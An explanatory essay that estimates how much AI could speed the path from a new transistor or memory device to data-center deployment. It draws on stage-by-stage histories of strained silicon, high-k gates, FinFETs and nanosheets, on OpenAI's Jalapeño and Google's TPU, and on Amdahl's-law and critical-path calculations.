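# How far AI could shorten the path from a new computing device to data-center deployment

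## The stages between a device idea and a running data center

A computing device is the smallest physical part of a chip that switches, stores or carries information. The most familiar is the transistor, which switches a current on or off to represent a 1 or a 0. A data-center processor contains billions of them. Researchers sometimes propose a device that might outperform the silicon transistor or the standard memory cell, but the few proposals that succeed take many years to reach a data center. AI now helps with parts of that work. How much sooner a new device could arrive depends on which parts, because a stage that AI barely helps with still takes about as long as before.

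In June 2026 OpenAI presented Jalapeño, a chip it developed with Broadcom for inference, the running of trained models to answer users. OpenAI (2026) says the project took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished layout goes to the factory, and credits its own models with some of the speed. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, start counting when OpenAI began hiring the team and get about 16 months to the same tape-out in November 2025, which is still fast.

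The nanosheet transistor took longer. Its gate, the electrode that switches the current, completely surrounds a stack of thin horizontal silicon sheets, which gives it tighter control and reduces leakage. Communications of the ACM printed a 2017 scan of a nanosheet test device from an IBM-led research alliance. Samsung started initial production of its version in June 2022. Jacobs reports in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production in the last quarter of 2025. That was eight years after the IBM alliance's test device, which itself followed earlier laboratory work, so the full path probably took more than a decade.

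OpenAI's engineers designed for N3P, a TSMC manufacturing process already in its second year of volume production. The nanosheet transistor, by contrast, required TSMC to develop a new process first.

### How a factory makes a chip

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 millimeters across in modern factories, on which machines build many chips at once. For each layer, they deposit a film, project a pattern onto it through a mask (a plate that carries the layer's layout) and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. According to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), the whole process involves thousands of steps and takes three to four months. A foundry is a company that makes chips from other firms' designs.

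A process node is one generation of the foundry's recipe. TSMC's N3 and N2 nodes are named after three and two nanometers, but the numbers don't measure any one part of the transistor. The foundry gives customers a process design kit (PDK) instead of the recipe itself. The PDK is a set of files that describe which devices the process offers, how each behaves electrically, and how closely the designer may pack them.

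Once engineers have the kit, they write the chip's behavior as code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which describes how data moves between storage elements on each clock cycle. Software then translates the code into logic gates, places them and wires them together. After tape-out, the foundry makes the chips, and the share that work is the yield. A wafer costs the foundry about the same to make whether or not its chips work, so yield strongly affects whether a product can make money.

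### The seven stages and the tests that end them

| Stage | Who does the work | What goes in | What comes out | Test that ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Physicists, chemists and materials scientists | A physical effect or candidate material | A measured effect that could switch, store or carry information | Other samples, and preferably other laboratories, reproduce the effect |
| Device design | Device engineers in universities and companies | The effect and its material | A working device with a fixed structure and an electrical model | Many devices, not one, meet targets for speed, energy, size and lifetime |
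| Process integration | Process engineers at a foundry or pilot line, with equipment makers | The device and its laboratory recipe | A full manufacturing sequence and its PDK | Test wafers show the new device and everything around it working, at a stable yield |
| Circuit design | Chip architects, RTL writers, verification and layout engineers | The PDK and a product specification | A finished layout | The layout passes the final checks on function, timing, power and manufacturing rules, and tapes out |
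| Validation | Test and reliability engineers | The layout, then the first manufactured chips | A chip and system fit for volume production | Chips work in real systems and survive qualification, the formal reliability tests |
| Manufacturing ramp | Foundry, memory and packaging suppliers, rack builders | The qualified design | A steady supply of installed systems | Output and yield reach the level that the buyer's plans need |
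| Software adoption | Compiler and model-serving engineers, data-center operators | Installed systems and existing programs | Workloads running on the new hardware | The operator moves production work onto it and keeps it there |

Wong and colleagues divide the development of a chip into thirteen steps, from planning to volume production. Almost all of them fall within circuit design, validation and ramp, because a chip company normally uses existing devices and an existing manufacturing process. A new device has to go through three more stages before circuit design.

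Discovery and device design both happen in laboratories, but they are separate stages. Discovery might yield a film whose electrical resistance changes after a voltage pulse and stays changed. The device engineer then has to make that film into a part with a known size and predictable behavior. A chip will need billions of copies of that part, so a single record-breaking sample proves little. SemiAnalysis' *The Future of the Transistor* describes an ideal transistor as one that conducts as much current as possible when on, lets none through when off, and switches as quickly as possible. Real devices fall short on all three, and engineers usually sacrifice some of one to improve another.

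Process integration combines the steps that make the device with those that make the rest of the chip. The temperature needed to form a good film may damage the metal wiring beneath it, and a change to one step can cause problems in a later one. *Innovating at Speed and at Scale* (Gottscho, Levine and colleagues, 2022) describes a series of facilities for this work, from coupons, small pieces of material on which researchers can try things cheaply, through 150- and 200-millimeter wafers, to pilot lines at the full 300 millimeters. A recipe that works on a coupon does not transfer directly to a wafer, and the paper treats how to transfer it as an open research problem.

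Chip engineers also distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking a design on computers before tape-out, and it is part of circuit design. Validation means testing manufactured chips, and this stage includes the months the factory takes to make the first batch. Engineers then mount those chips on test boards, look for faults, and run some of them under stress to expose early failures. Wong and colleagues note that the first version of a chip, which the industry labels A0, rarely goes into production. A serious fault requires a respin, in which the factory makes the chip again with new masks, adding months to the schedule.

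Even a fully validated chip is of little use until it is available in large numbers and has software that runs well on it. Large-scale deployment requires foundry capacity, high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging, boards, racks and a building with power. Engineers also have to write fast versions of the operations that each model uses, and then operators who already have working hardware have to decide that switching is worth the trouble.

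### Overlap and repetition

In real projects, the stages in the table overlap, and some have to be repeated. Firmware and software teams often start work on emulators, machines that imitate the unfinished chip, while other engineers are still working on the layout. Wong and colleagues describe how a fault found in verification sends engineers back to the RTL, and how a timing failure in the layout can force them to rework the circuit.

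Stages overlap at the foundry too. TSMC wrote in its 2025 annual report that its N2 process, which uses nanosheet transistors, moved that year from consolidating its baseline to raising yield. In the same year, customers qualified circuit blocks for N2 and taped out new products, and volume production began. Process integration, circuit design, validation and ramp were therefore all under way on N2 within a year. Jalapeño's stages also overlapped, on a smaller scale. By August 2026, a second version, B0, was already in the factory while engineers tested A0.

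A stage therefore can't finish until the previous stage has passed its test, but it can usually start earlier. For example, designers can begin with a preliminary PDK. TSMC offered carmakers' suppliers one for an automotive process in 2023, two years before it released version 1.0. Starting early is risky because a late change to the process can undo some of the designers' work.

### Three starting points

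Claims about how fast AI can deliver "new hardware" often leave out the stage at which the hardware starts. A device that needs new materials or new physics must go through all seven stages. A device that works in a laboratory, but that nobody has built into a production process, has completed discovery and much of device design. A new chip on an existing process starts at circuit design. Jalapeño belongs in this last group, so its nine months are not direct evidence of how long a new kind of transistor would take.

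Gottscho and colleagues explain why the earlier starting points are much harder. Foundries run near full capacity to stay profitable and resist changing a standard process, even when the change only rearranges familiar materials. They call it almost impossible to hire a foundry to work with unfamiliar materials, which could contaminate its tools. They were arguing for a national network of research facilities in the United States, so they had reason to stress the obstacle. It applies mainly to outsiders, such as university groups and start-ups, who need a foundry to agree to take up their device. A foundry can decide to bring in a new device itself, as TSMC did with nanosheets.

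Closely related devices can be at different stages, as two of TSMC's magnetic memories show. Its second-generation magnetoresistive memory, which stores a bit in the direction of a layer's magnetization, passed automotive qualification in 2025. The same year, TSMC demonstrated a variant with a 48 percent smaller cell that switches by a different mechanism, spin-orbit torque. The variant was a conference result and still had to go through process integration.

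Analog in-memory computing is a more ambitious candidate. Ordinary processors spend much of their time and energy moving numbers between memory and arithmetic units, while an in-memory design does the arithmetic inside the memory array. Each memory cell stores a number as its conductance *G*. A voltage *V* across the cell produces a current *G* × *V*, and the currents from a column of cells add up on a shared wire. The total, *G*₁*V*₁ + *G*₂*V*₂ + …, is a sum of products, the operation neural networks perform most.

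One suitable cell is resistive memory, which is well advanced as plain memory but still in research as a computing element. TSMC's third generation passed consumer-grade qualification for production in 2025. TSMC also reports a processor, presented in *Nature* in March 2025, that combines resistive memory with conventional memory cells for in-memory computing, but that chip was for edge devices, meaning small machines outside the data center. The memory qualification only partly carries over to computing, because a memory cell has to keep a 0 distinct from a 1, while an analog computing cell may have to hold many values in between without drifting. For data-center use, analog in-memory computing therefore belongs with the devices that work in a laboratory but lack a production process of their own, though foundries already handle some of the materials.

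Photonic hardware also needs a distinction, between devices that communicate with light and devices that compute with it. TSMC has been developing a photonic engine that sits beside a processor and sends data as light. It reached 200 gigabits per second with several customers in 2025, and the company planned volume production for 2026. A photonic processor would use light to do the arithmetic itself and would have to pass its own tests. Experience producing optical links should help such a processor through process integration, but shipping links doesn't show that optical arithmetic is ready.

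### What counts as deployment

The path ends at deployment, which here means paid or production work at scale. Demonstrations don't count, however good the results. This distinction matters for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip because the announcement's summary gives nine months "from design to production", while the body makes clear that the nine months end at tape-out. In June 2026, OpenAI was running AI models on engineering samples in its laboratory. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that the company planned to start serving customer queries with the chip later that year.

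Two months later, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that the chip was performing well, but production qualification and software work were continuing, with first deployment due by the end of the year. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* refers to internal deployment, but the phrase could equally mean a few racks under test or a production service.

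Evidence of large-scale deployment came later and is less certain. On December 1, CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report, which Reuters could not verify, of talks about installing some 300 megawatts of the chips in one data center. At the chip's rated 700 watts, that would be at most about 430,000 chips, and fewer if the 300 megawatts also covers cooling and other equipment. Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually over 2027, with most of the output near the end of the year. On that schedule, most of the chips would arrive about two years after tape-out, which took nine months to reach.

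## How long past devices took and where the years went

The nanosheet transistor took eight years to get from the IBM alliance's test device to volume production at TSMC. Engineers had already made three other large changes to the silicon transistor since 2000. First they put the silicon under mechanical strain, which lets current flow through it more easily. Then they replaced the gate and the insulator beneath it with new materials, together called a high-k metal gate. Next they introduced the FinFET, in which the silicon stands up as a thin fin and the gate covers three of its sides. The nanosheet is a type of gate-all-around transistor, in which the gate covers the fourth side too.

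Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, estimated the time from first prototype to high-volume manufacturing for all four changes. They got about 12 years for strained silicon, 40 for the high-k insulator, 24 for the FinFET and 34 for gate-all-around. These figures come from an informal table of six improvements, which were the first that came to mind for one of the two. The other two entries, at 18 and 25 years, are lithography techniques, not devices. According to a footnote, the search for prototypes was not exhaustive, so earlier ones may exist.

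A first prototype is only one possible starting point. For each device, the table below lists an early starting date and a later one that is at least as defensible.

| Device | Early start | Later start | First volume production | Years from each start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strained silicon | 1992: first transistors presented | 2000: Intel finds the form it later sold | 2003, Intel | 11 or 3 |
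| High-k metal gate | 1967: transistors with metal-oxide insulators | Mid-1990s: the industry starts looking for a replacement insulator | 2007, Intel | 40 or about 12 |
| FinFET | 1987: a related device | 1998: prototype at Berkeley | 2011, Intel | 24 or 13 |
| Gate-all-around | 1988: first prototype | 2017: the IBM alliance's nanosheet | 2022, Samsung; 2025, TSMC | 34 or 5 (Samsung); 37 or 8 (TSMC) |

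The four changes took an average of 27 years counting from the early start dates and eight years counting from the later ones, using Samsung's date for the last row.

The production dates are firmer. Bohr, who led Intel's work on strained silicon, puts the first product shipments in 2003. The Register (2011) gives 2004 for Prescott, the first processor made this way. Intel had planned to introduce Prescott in the second half of 2003, so 2003 may be the year of the first shipments and 2004 the year of the public launch. *A 45nm Logic Technology with High-k + Metal Gate Transistors, Strained Silicon* (Mistry, Allen and colleagues) describes Intel's high-k process as the first in high-volume manufacturing, and *Lessons from Building a Global Technological Roadmap at the Innovation Frontier* (Gargini, 2014) gives the year as 2007. *2D to 3D MOS Technology Evolution for Circuit Designers* (Loke,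 2012) lists Intel's FinFET as already in production, which is consistent with the 2011 date but doesn't confirm it. TSMC's 2025 date was a forecast when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote, and TSMC met it.

The early starts are much weaker. In 1967 the ordinary insulator, silicon dioxide, still had decades of improvement ahead, and there was no pressing need for a transistor with a different oxide. The 1988 gate-all-around prototype didn't establish how to manufacture such a transistor. Gargini, who directed technology strategy at Intel and chaired the industry's roadmap, predicted in 1998 that silicon transistors would end up with a metal gate all around. According to McLellan's *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2017), nobody then knew how to build such a device or whether it would work.

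### Strained silicon, stage by stage

Chips pair n-type transistors, in which electrons carry the current, with p-type transistors, in which holes carry it. Holes are gaps left by missing electrons, and they behave like positive charges. Electrons and holes both move more easily through silicon under the right strain.

Researchers first strained silicon by growing a thin layer of it on a crystal of silicon and germanium. The germanium makes the atoms in that crystal sit further apart than in pure silicon, so the layer on top stretches to match. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, this raises mobility, the ease with which charge carriers move, by about 60 percent for electrons and 50 percent for holes. Welser, Hoyt and Gibbons presented transistors of this kind in 1992. James, reviewing the papers from a 2016 chip conference, could find no earlier report.

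This version's special wafers were expensive, and defects in the crystal underneath spread up into the silicon. Stanford, MIT and IBM published extensively on the method into the early 2000s, but as James remembers it, it never reached production.

Intel came to a different version of strained silicon by accident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Speed of Chips Accelerates With Unwitting Discovery* (2004), Bohr's team was trying to lower the electrical resistance of its transistors in the summer of 2000 when one experiment gave results too good for lower resistance to explain. The cause was strain, and Bohr said that in the first half of 2001 the team combined two ways of producing it locally, both of which worked on ordinary wafers. Silicon-germanium at both ends of the p-type transistor's channel squeezed it, and a film of silicon nitride over the n-type transistor stretched its channel.

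Test chips gave the first yield results in the same months, and by mid-2001 Intel had committed to using the method in its next manufacturing process, called 90 nanometer. From early 2002, program manager Scott Thompson had to get the new transistors and the wiring above them to meet their performance, yield and reliability targets together. Intel expected to reuse about 75 percent of the tools from its previous process. Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel Strains Ahead With 90nm* (2003) reported that the company would ramp up production that year in Oregon and New Mexico and bring the process to Ireland in the first half of 2004.

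About eight of the eleven years had therefore passed before Intel's experiment. Those years went to discovery and device design, mostly for a version that the industry abandoned. Intel then took one year to settle on a device and two more for process integration, validation and the start of the production ramp, all of which overlapped. Circuit design and software adoption added almost no time, because Intel was designing a new processor anyway and existing programs ran on it unchanged.

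Three years is very fast for a new transistor feature. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention a comparable case outside logic, a new kind of magnetic disk head that took about five years to go from breakthrough to mass production. They point out that the new head only swapped one set of thin films for another. Intel also kept most of the old structure and tools.

### High-k metal gates, stage by stage

The gate of a transistor acts on the silicon through an insulator, and its grip depends on the capacitance per unit of area:

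*C* = *k* × *ε*₀ / *t*

Here *t* is the insulator's thickness, *ε*₀ is a physical constant, and *k* is the insulator's dielectric constant, which measures how strongly the material responds to an electric field. For decades engineers increased *C* by making the insulator thinner. Keast (2006) noted that the thinning had stopped in 2003 at about 1.2 nanometers, or three to four layers of atoms. At that thickness, electrons leak through the insulator.

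Another way to increase *C* is to raise *k*. A material with three times the *k* can be three times as thick and give the gate the same control, while leaking far less. McLellan reports that using 3 nanometers of hafnium oxide let the industry avoid thinning the old insulator to 1 nanometer.

According to Gargini, the industry became alarmed in 1995, when it could see that the insulator would shrink to a single layer of atoms by 2005 if the trend continued. University groups worked on the problem first and passed their results to two research consortia, Sematech in the United States and IMEC in Belgium. Company laboratories were producing the new transistors by 2003, and the transistors were in manufacturing by 2007, "after 10 years of incubation".

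Mistry and colleagues list the problems Intel had to solve before then. Charge carriers moved more slowly under the new insulator, the transistor's switching voltage was hard to set, and reliability was poor. Replacing the silicon gate with a metal one dealt with the first two problems. But metal gates were sensitive to heat, and later manufacturing steps required high temperatures.

Intel solved this by changing the order of the steps. The factory laid down the high-k insulator and put a dummy gate of ordinary silicon on top. It ran the high-temperature steps, removed the dummy gate, and filled the space with metal, using different metals for n-type and p-type transistors. The sequence also had to preserve the strained silicon Intel had introduced two process generations earlier.

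In January 2006 Intel had a fully working memory test chip with more than a billion of these transistors. Gate leakage fell more than 25-fold in n-type transistors and 1,000-fold in p-type. The reliability team had decades of knowledge about defects in silicon dioxide, but the high-k material introduced new kinds. The team had to suppress these defects while the insulator withstood a 30 percent stronger electric field. Intel later matched its yield in a second factory.

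By Gargini's dates, the research took about eight years, from 1995 to 2003. Turning a laboratory transistor into a working process took up to three years, and reaching volume production took less than two. The dates are round, so the boundaries could easily be off by a year. But as with strained silicon, most of the time passed before any company had a production process built around the device.

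### Working time and waiting time

In a 2017 keynote, Gargini argued that universities and laboratories work on an idea for ten years, and then manufacturers and equipment makers spend about five more bringing it to market. Semiconductor Digest's *Look Now for Answers in the Next Decade* reported an earlier talk in which he described how Intel increased its spending as the risk fell. The company began with outside research, mostly at universities, then evaluated a few options itself and narrowed them in a phase called pathfinding before paying for full development and manufacturing.

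Gargini said in 2017 that more money could add people and equipment, but "you can't buy more time". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote Sri Samavedam of IMEC as saying that a demonstrated concept usually takes about 20 years to reach manufacturing.

Both men had watched many devices go through this process, so their estimates are good evidence of how long the work took, but weaker evidence of how long it had to take. The industry's roadmap looks 15 years ahead so that research starts in time for an expected need. A laboratory that finished five years early would have gained little, because factories had no reason to adopt its device yet.

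The FinFET shows this kind of scheduling. Four years after the Berkeley prototype, Cleavelin (2002) presented a timeline in which flat transistors would stay in use for up to seven more years and non-flat ones, with the FinFET among the candidates, were seven to twelve years away. Intel's FinFET went into production nine years after that timeline was presented. Meanwhile, strained silicon and high-k metal gates had extended the use of flat transistors. Kuhn (2009), of Intel, described both as repairs to the older technology. Strain made up for the loss of gains that shrinking had once brought automatically, and the high-k material let engineers resume reducing the insulator's electrical thickness.

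For some of the FinFET's thirteen years, therefore, the device was available for development but nobody yet needed it in a product. It is hard to say how many years, because work on it continued. In May 2009, Chen of IBM was still listing ways in which one FinFET differed from the next, including fin thickness and gate length. By 2012, Intel was in production, and Loke described the leading foundries as "frantically" trying to make a version they could manufacture.

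An old idea can also become easier over time as other people improve the tools. James thought the abandoned form of strained silicon might be worth another look after twenty years, because factories had better control of defects by then and a narrow fin would stop the remaining ones from spreading. A company that wanted to skip those years would have had to develop the better tools itself.

How much AI could shorten the total time depends on how much of that time was work rather than waiting. Suppose that the high-k gate's 40 years contained 12 years of concentrated work and 28 of waiting, and that AI had halved the work. The total would have fallen from 40 years to 34, a speedup of less than 1.2. A similar device that buyers wanted immediately would have gone from 12 years to six, a speedup of two. Someone who treats all 40 years as work will overestimate how hard it is to build a new device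 today, and may also credit AI with a large speedup that is due to customers no longer being willing to wait.

### Google's first TPU

Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip for neural networks. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google designed, verified, built and deployed the first version in 15 months. According to the slides for the same work, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, the project started in 2014, and the 15 months included inventing the architecture and the compiler.

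Google could move that fast partly because the TPU, like Jalapeño, used an existing manufacturing process, in this case a 28-nanometer one. The engineers also kept the design simple. They put the chip on a card that plugged into existing servers, and had the server send it instructions to make the hardware easier to debug. They left out circuits for skipping zeros in a calculation because those would have delayed deployment, and chose the size of the main on-chip memory partly to make the compiler easier to write. Control logic, which is hard to design, took up only 2 percent of the chip.

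The TPU is a useful check on claims about OpenAI's Jalapeño. Google took the TPU all the way to deployment in 15 months, a decade earlier and without today's AI models, while Jalapeño took about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. The TPU shows that a small, determined project on an existing process could be quick without AI. AI may still have helped with Jalapeño, which is a more complicated chip on a much more advanced process.

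Google deployed its first TPU nine years after it began discussing custom chips in 2006, though the project itself took 15 months. Until 2013 Google had little reason to build one, because the few programs that could use it ran almost free on spare capacity in its data centers. Then a projection showed that three minutes of voice search per person per day would require Google to double those data centers. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), the next version was well under way when Google announced the first TPU in May 2016, and Google deployed it a year later.

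### The devices that tables leave out

All four devices in the table succeeded, but 3D XPoint, a memory from Intel and Micron, failed after reaching the market. The companies announced it in July 2015, after what they described as more than a decade of research and development. It was meant to fill the gap between ordinary working memory, which is fast but loses its data when the power goes off, and flash storage, which keeps its data but is slower. Intel began selling it in 2017 under the name Optane.

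Micron gave up on 3D XPoint in 2021, saying the market didn't justify the investment it still needed, and Intel began to wind down its Optane business the following year. A table that ends at volume production would still list 3D XPoint as a success. The memory worked, and customers had installed it, but it cost more than flash and was slower than ordinary memory. Programmers also had to rewrite software to get the full benefit of working memory that keeps its contents when the power is off.

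As of 2026, no mainstream processor uses carbon nanotube transistors, though *Multimillion Atom Simulations with NEMO 3-D* (2009) dates the first one to 1998, the same year as Berkeley's FinFET. A nanotube is a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon rolled into a tube, and it conducts current very easily. Some tubes behave like metal wires and never switch off, so a manufacturer has to remove nearly all of those and then place billions of good tubes where the circuit needs them. In 2017, Gargini still expected nanotubes to become the standard switch eventually, if the industry could solve the manufacturing problems.

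Leaving such cases out produces survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by its successful members. If four of ten new devices reach production after 10, 12, 15 and 24 years and the other six never do, the median time for the successes is 13.5 years. There is no median time for all ten, because more than half never reach production. The 13.5-year median would be a fair guide for a device already known to succeed, but nobody knows at the start which devices will.

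Alongside their six successes, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list nine families of candidates to replace the silicon transistor, among them optical computing, magnetic computing and nanotubes, and judge that none is close. The table of successes also includes some failed work. Its row "Strained silicon, 1992 to 2003" covers both the version that Intel sold and an earlier one that consumed most of the research and never reached a factory. If AI had helped researchers see sooner that the earlier version's special wafers were a dead end, it might have saved more time than any improvement to Intel's final three years.

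## How speedups in single stages combine

Strained silicon took eleven years, and Intel's own work filled only the last three. If AI had halved those three years, the total would have fallen to 9.5 years, a speedup of 1.16. Halving the first eight years instead would have cut the total to seven years, a speedup of 1.57, because that part of the work was much longer.

### Adding up the stages

Suppose that the stages of a project run one after another. Stage *i* used to take *T*ᵢ years, and the whole project took *T* years. If the stage speeds up by a factor of *s*ᵢ, it now takes *T*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ years. The end-to-end speedup *S* is the old total divided by the new one:

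*S* = *T* / (*T*₁/*s*₁ + *T*₂/*s*₂ + …)

Let *w*ᵢ = *T*ᵢ/*T* be the stage's share of the old time. Dividing the top and bottom by *T* gives

*S* = 1 / (*w*₁/*s*₁ + *w*₂/*s*₂ + …)

*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) derives the same formula for the sections of a computer program. The formula is a weighted harmonic mean, a kind of average that low values pull down sharply. If half of a project goes ten times faster and the other half doesn't change, the ordinary average of the two speedups is 5.5, but the formula gives 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. Even if the first half took no time, the project would only be twice as fast, because the second half would take as long as before. In general, if a share *f* of the old time doesn't change, the end-to-end speedup can't exceed 1/*f*.

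Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl of IBM. Amdahl (1967) argued against computers made of many processors working together. About 40 percent of the instructions in production programs did data-management housekeeping, which seemed to be sequential. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve the housekeeping but probably couldn't cut it to a third. Halving it would leave 20 percent of the original work and limit the overall speedup to five times, while cutting it to a third would leave 13 percent and limit the speedup to 7.5 times. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times.

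His paper contained no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gave the usual version, in which *N* processors speed up everything except a serial share *f*:

*S* = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*N*)

This is the general formula with two stages, one of which has a speedup of 1.

The derivation works for any project whose durations add up, not just for computing. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI, with AI agents in place of processors and routine subtasks in place of work that processors can share. The serial part is the thinking that is new to the task, which a person has to do. Adding agents doesn't shorten that part, much as adding programmers to a late project can delay it further because they have to keep each other informed.

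The slow part of a device project is harder to identify than the serial part of a program, though. Process integration may take years because experiments depend on one another, a furnace is busy, or engineers chose the wrong experiment, and AI might help with some of these causes. Amdahl noted that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, even though nobody could easily foresee how. Assuming a speedup of 1 for a stage, meaning that AI doesn't shorten it, therefore requires evidence.

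### A 15-year example

The example path uses round numbers that don't come from any real device. Its 15-year total matches Gargini's rough estimate of the time from first research to market, but the division into stages is only for illustration. The last two columns assume that AI speeds up discovery, device design, circuit design and software adoption tenfold and doesn't change the length of the other three stages.

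| Stage | Old duration (years) | Share of old time | New duration (years) | Share of new time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 3 | 20% | 0.3 | 4% |
| Device design | 2 | 13% | 0.2 | 3% |
| Process integration | 4 | 27% | 4 | 51% |
| Circuit design | 2 | 13% | 0.2 | 3% |
| Validation | 1 | 7% | 1 | 13% |
| Manufacturing ramp | 2 | 13% | 2 | 26% |
| Software adoption | 1 | 7% | 0.1 | 1% |
| Total | 15 | 100% | 7.8 | 100%, before rounding |

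If AI halves the time circuit design takes and the other stages stay the same, the path takes 14 years, a speedup of 1.07. If circuit design were instant, the path would take 13 years, a speedup of 1.15. Even if AI made chip design a hundred times faster, a new device would therefore arrive less than two years sooner.

Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, makes the same point about the work inside a chip project. Wang assumes, without measuring it, that writing the design takes 20 percent of the time. If AI does that part 20 times faster, the whole job goes only 1.235 times faster. Infinite speed would raise that to 1.25.

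Speeding up all four stages tenfold shortens the path much more, because their combined time falls from eight years to 0.8. The other three stages still take seven years, so the total is 7.8 years and the end-to-end speedup is 1.92. If the four stages took no time, the path would last seven years, which is less than ten months shorter and a speedup of 2.14.

These results depend on how long each stage took before AI. If discovery had taken ten years instead of three, the same tenfold speedups would shorten a 22-year path to 8.5 years, a speedup of 2.59. If process integration had taken eight years instead of four, they would shorten a 19-year path to 11.8 years, a speedup of 1.61. The starting date also matters, because counting from an early laboratory demonstration adds years to discovery and so gives a larger speedup from the same tools.

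### How the limiting stage changes

Process integration is the longest stage in the example path even before the tenfold speedups, which raise its share of the total time from about a quarter to just over half. Halving this stage would save two years in either case. That is a speedup of 1.15 on the original 15-year path and a further speedup of 1.34 on the shortened 7.8-year path.

Together, the two improvements shorten the path to 5.8 years, an end-to-end speedup of 2.59. This is a larger speedup than making the first four stages instant would give. Process integration and the manufacturing ramp would then take two years each, and halving either one would save another year. The tool that would save the most time at the start may therefore not be the best one to build next.

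*CLOPS* (2026) reports a measured shift of this kind in a quantum computer. From March to November 2025, engineers raised its speed from 250,000 to 330,000 layers of operations per second by improving only the software and control systems. The device could support about 365,000, so the system had gone from 68 percent of the device's limit to 90 percent. Perfect software could then have added only about 11 percent more speed, and going much faster would require improving the device.

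In the example path, speeding up four stages saves more than seven years, even though three stages don't improve at all. Amdahl's conclusion that effort spent on parallel speed was wasted unless sequential speed improved by nearly as much is therefore too harsh for this path. But speeding up the same four stages further would soon save very little additional time.

### When one stage affects another

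The formula treats each speedup separately, but a change in one stage can lengthen or shorten another. Suppose AI halves the time for circuit design, saving a year, but the hurried design has more faults and needs six extra months of validation. The path then takes 14.5 years instead of the 14 the formula gives. Wang warns that agents can produce more designs than engineers and checking tools can handle, reducing the number of accepted changes.

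Changes to one stage can also shorten a later one. A materials search that favors films able to withstand the heat of manufacturing might cut process integration from four years to three, even if the integration engineers work no faster. Discovery would take just as long as before, so its duration wouldn't reflect this benefit.

The order of tasks within a stage also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models work as a series of steps that a firm can give to people or to AI. The gain depends partly on whether the steps that suit AI are next to each other. A firm may gain most by giving AI a step that people do better, if this lets AI do several steps in a row. In the existing uses of AI that the paper examined, a step was more likely to go to AI if its neighbors did too, which fits the model.

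This helps explain why AI may speed up circuit design more than process integration, even if both involve a lot of computer work. An agent can write RTL, simulate it, read the error and try again, all on a computer. A process engineer's calculation usually leads to another wafer experiment, and the next calculation has to wait for the result.

### Overlapping stages and the critical path

Durations don't simply add up when stages overlap. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, describe a method for such projects, which they developed with the computer maker Remington Rand and the chemical company du Pont. The planner lists every job, how long it takes and which other jobs have to finish before it can start. Then, working forward from the first job:

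Earliest start = latest of the earliest finishes among the jobs it depends on

Earliest finish = earliest start + duration

The earliest the project can end is the earliest date its last job can finish. Working backward from that date gives the latest date each job can finish without delaying the project. A job's float is the time between its earliest and latest finish dates. Jobs with no float are critical, and at least one chain of critical jobs, called the critical path, runs from the start of the project to its end.

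Engineers first tested the method on the construction of a $10 million chemical plant. The plan had 393 jobs, but only about 10 percent were critical. The new schedule was two months shorter than du Pont's usual estimate, at no extra cost. Speeding up the critical jobs could save another two months for 1 percent more in direct costs.

The calculation found seven critical deliveries among the 156 deliveries and design deadlines in the plan. The company's regular planners had made their own list of critical deliveries and missed three of the seven. Even experienced people can misjudge which parts of a project control its finishing date.

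In the example path, software adoption begins only after the manufacturing ramp ends. Suppose engineers can do all of the software work on emulators and start a year before the first silicon arrives. They finish well before the ramp ends, so the path takes 14 years instead of 15, even without AI. Halving the time for circuit design would save just as much. In practice, operators need the chips before they can move production work onto them. If that move takes three months, starting early saves nine months instead of a year.

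Once software is off the critical path, speeding it up no longer changes the end date. In the simple version, the first silicon arrives at the end of year 11 and the ramp ends after year 14, so the software has three years of float. If AI speeds up discovery, device design and circuit design tenfold, the path falls from 14 years to 7.7, a speedup of 14/7.7, or 1.82. Dividing the old 15-year plan by 7.7 would give 1.95, but that would credit AI with a year that better scheduling saved.

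Overlap between stages can also leave less time for AI to save. If designers use a preliminary PDK to start circuit design a year before process integration ends, the original path shortens to 14 years. Tape-out still has to wait for the final PDK, so AI can then save at most one more year on circuit design, compared with two on the serial path.

Kelley and Walker observed that as managers shorten critical jobs, other jobs lose their float and become critical too. They also gave each job a "crash duration", the shortest time in which anyone could do it, whatever the cost. This resembles a stage's floor, but a crash duration from past projects can be longer than the true floor. Their team estimated crash durations by asking how much more labor each job could use, and AI may offer a different method.

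### Time, labor, cost and throughput

AI can save a lot of labor without bringing deployment forward. Suppose ten engineers spend 12 weeks writing analysis software while a factory makes test wafers, which also takes 12 weeks. If AI lets one engineer write the software in the same 12 weeks, the labor falls from 120 engineer-weeks to 12, but the wafers arrive on the same day as before. If all ten engineers used AI, they might finish in just over a week and then wait almost 11 weeks for the wafers.

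Wang describes the same problem in chip design, where faster work may not bring the finish date forward if the result has to wait for a review or for access to a tool. He proposes measuring the time until a responsible reviewer accepts a change, and reporting human effort and computing costs separately. Otherwise, a firm that finishes slightly earlier by buying ten times as many software licenses might look more efficient than it is.

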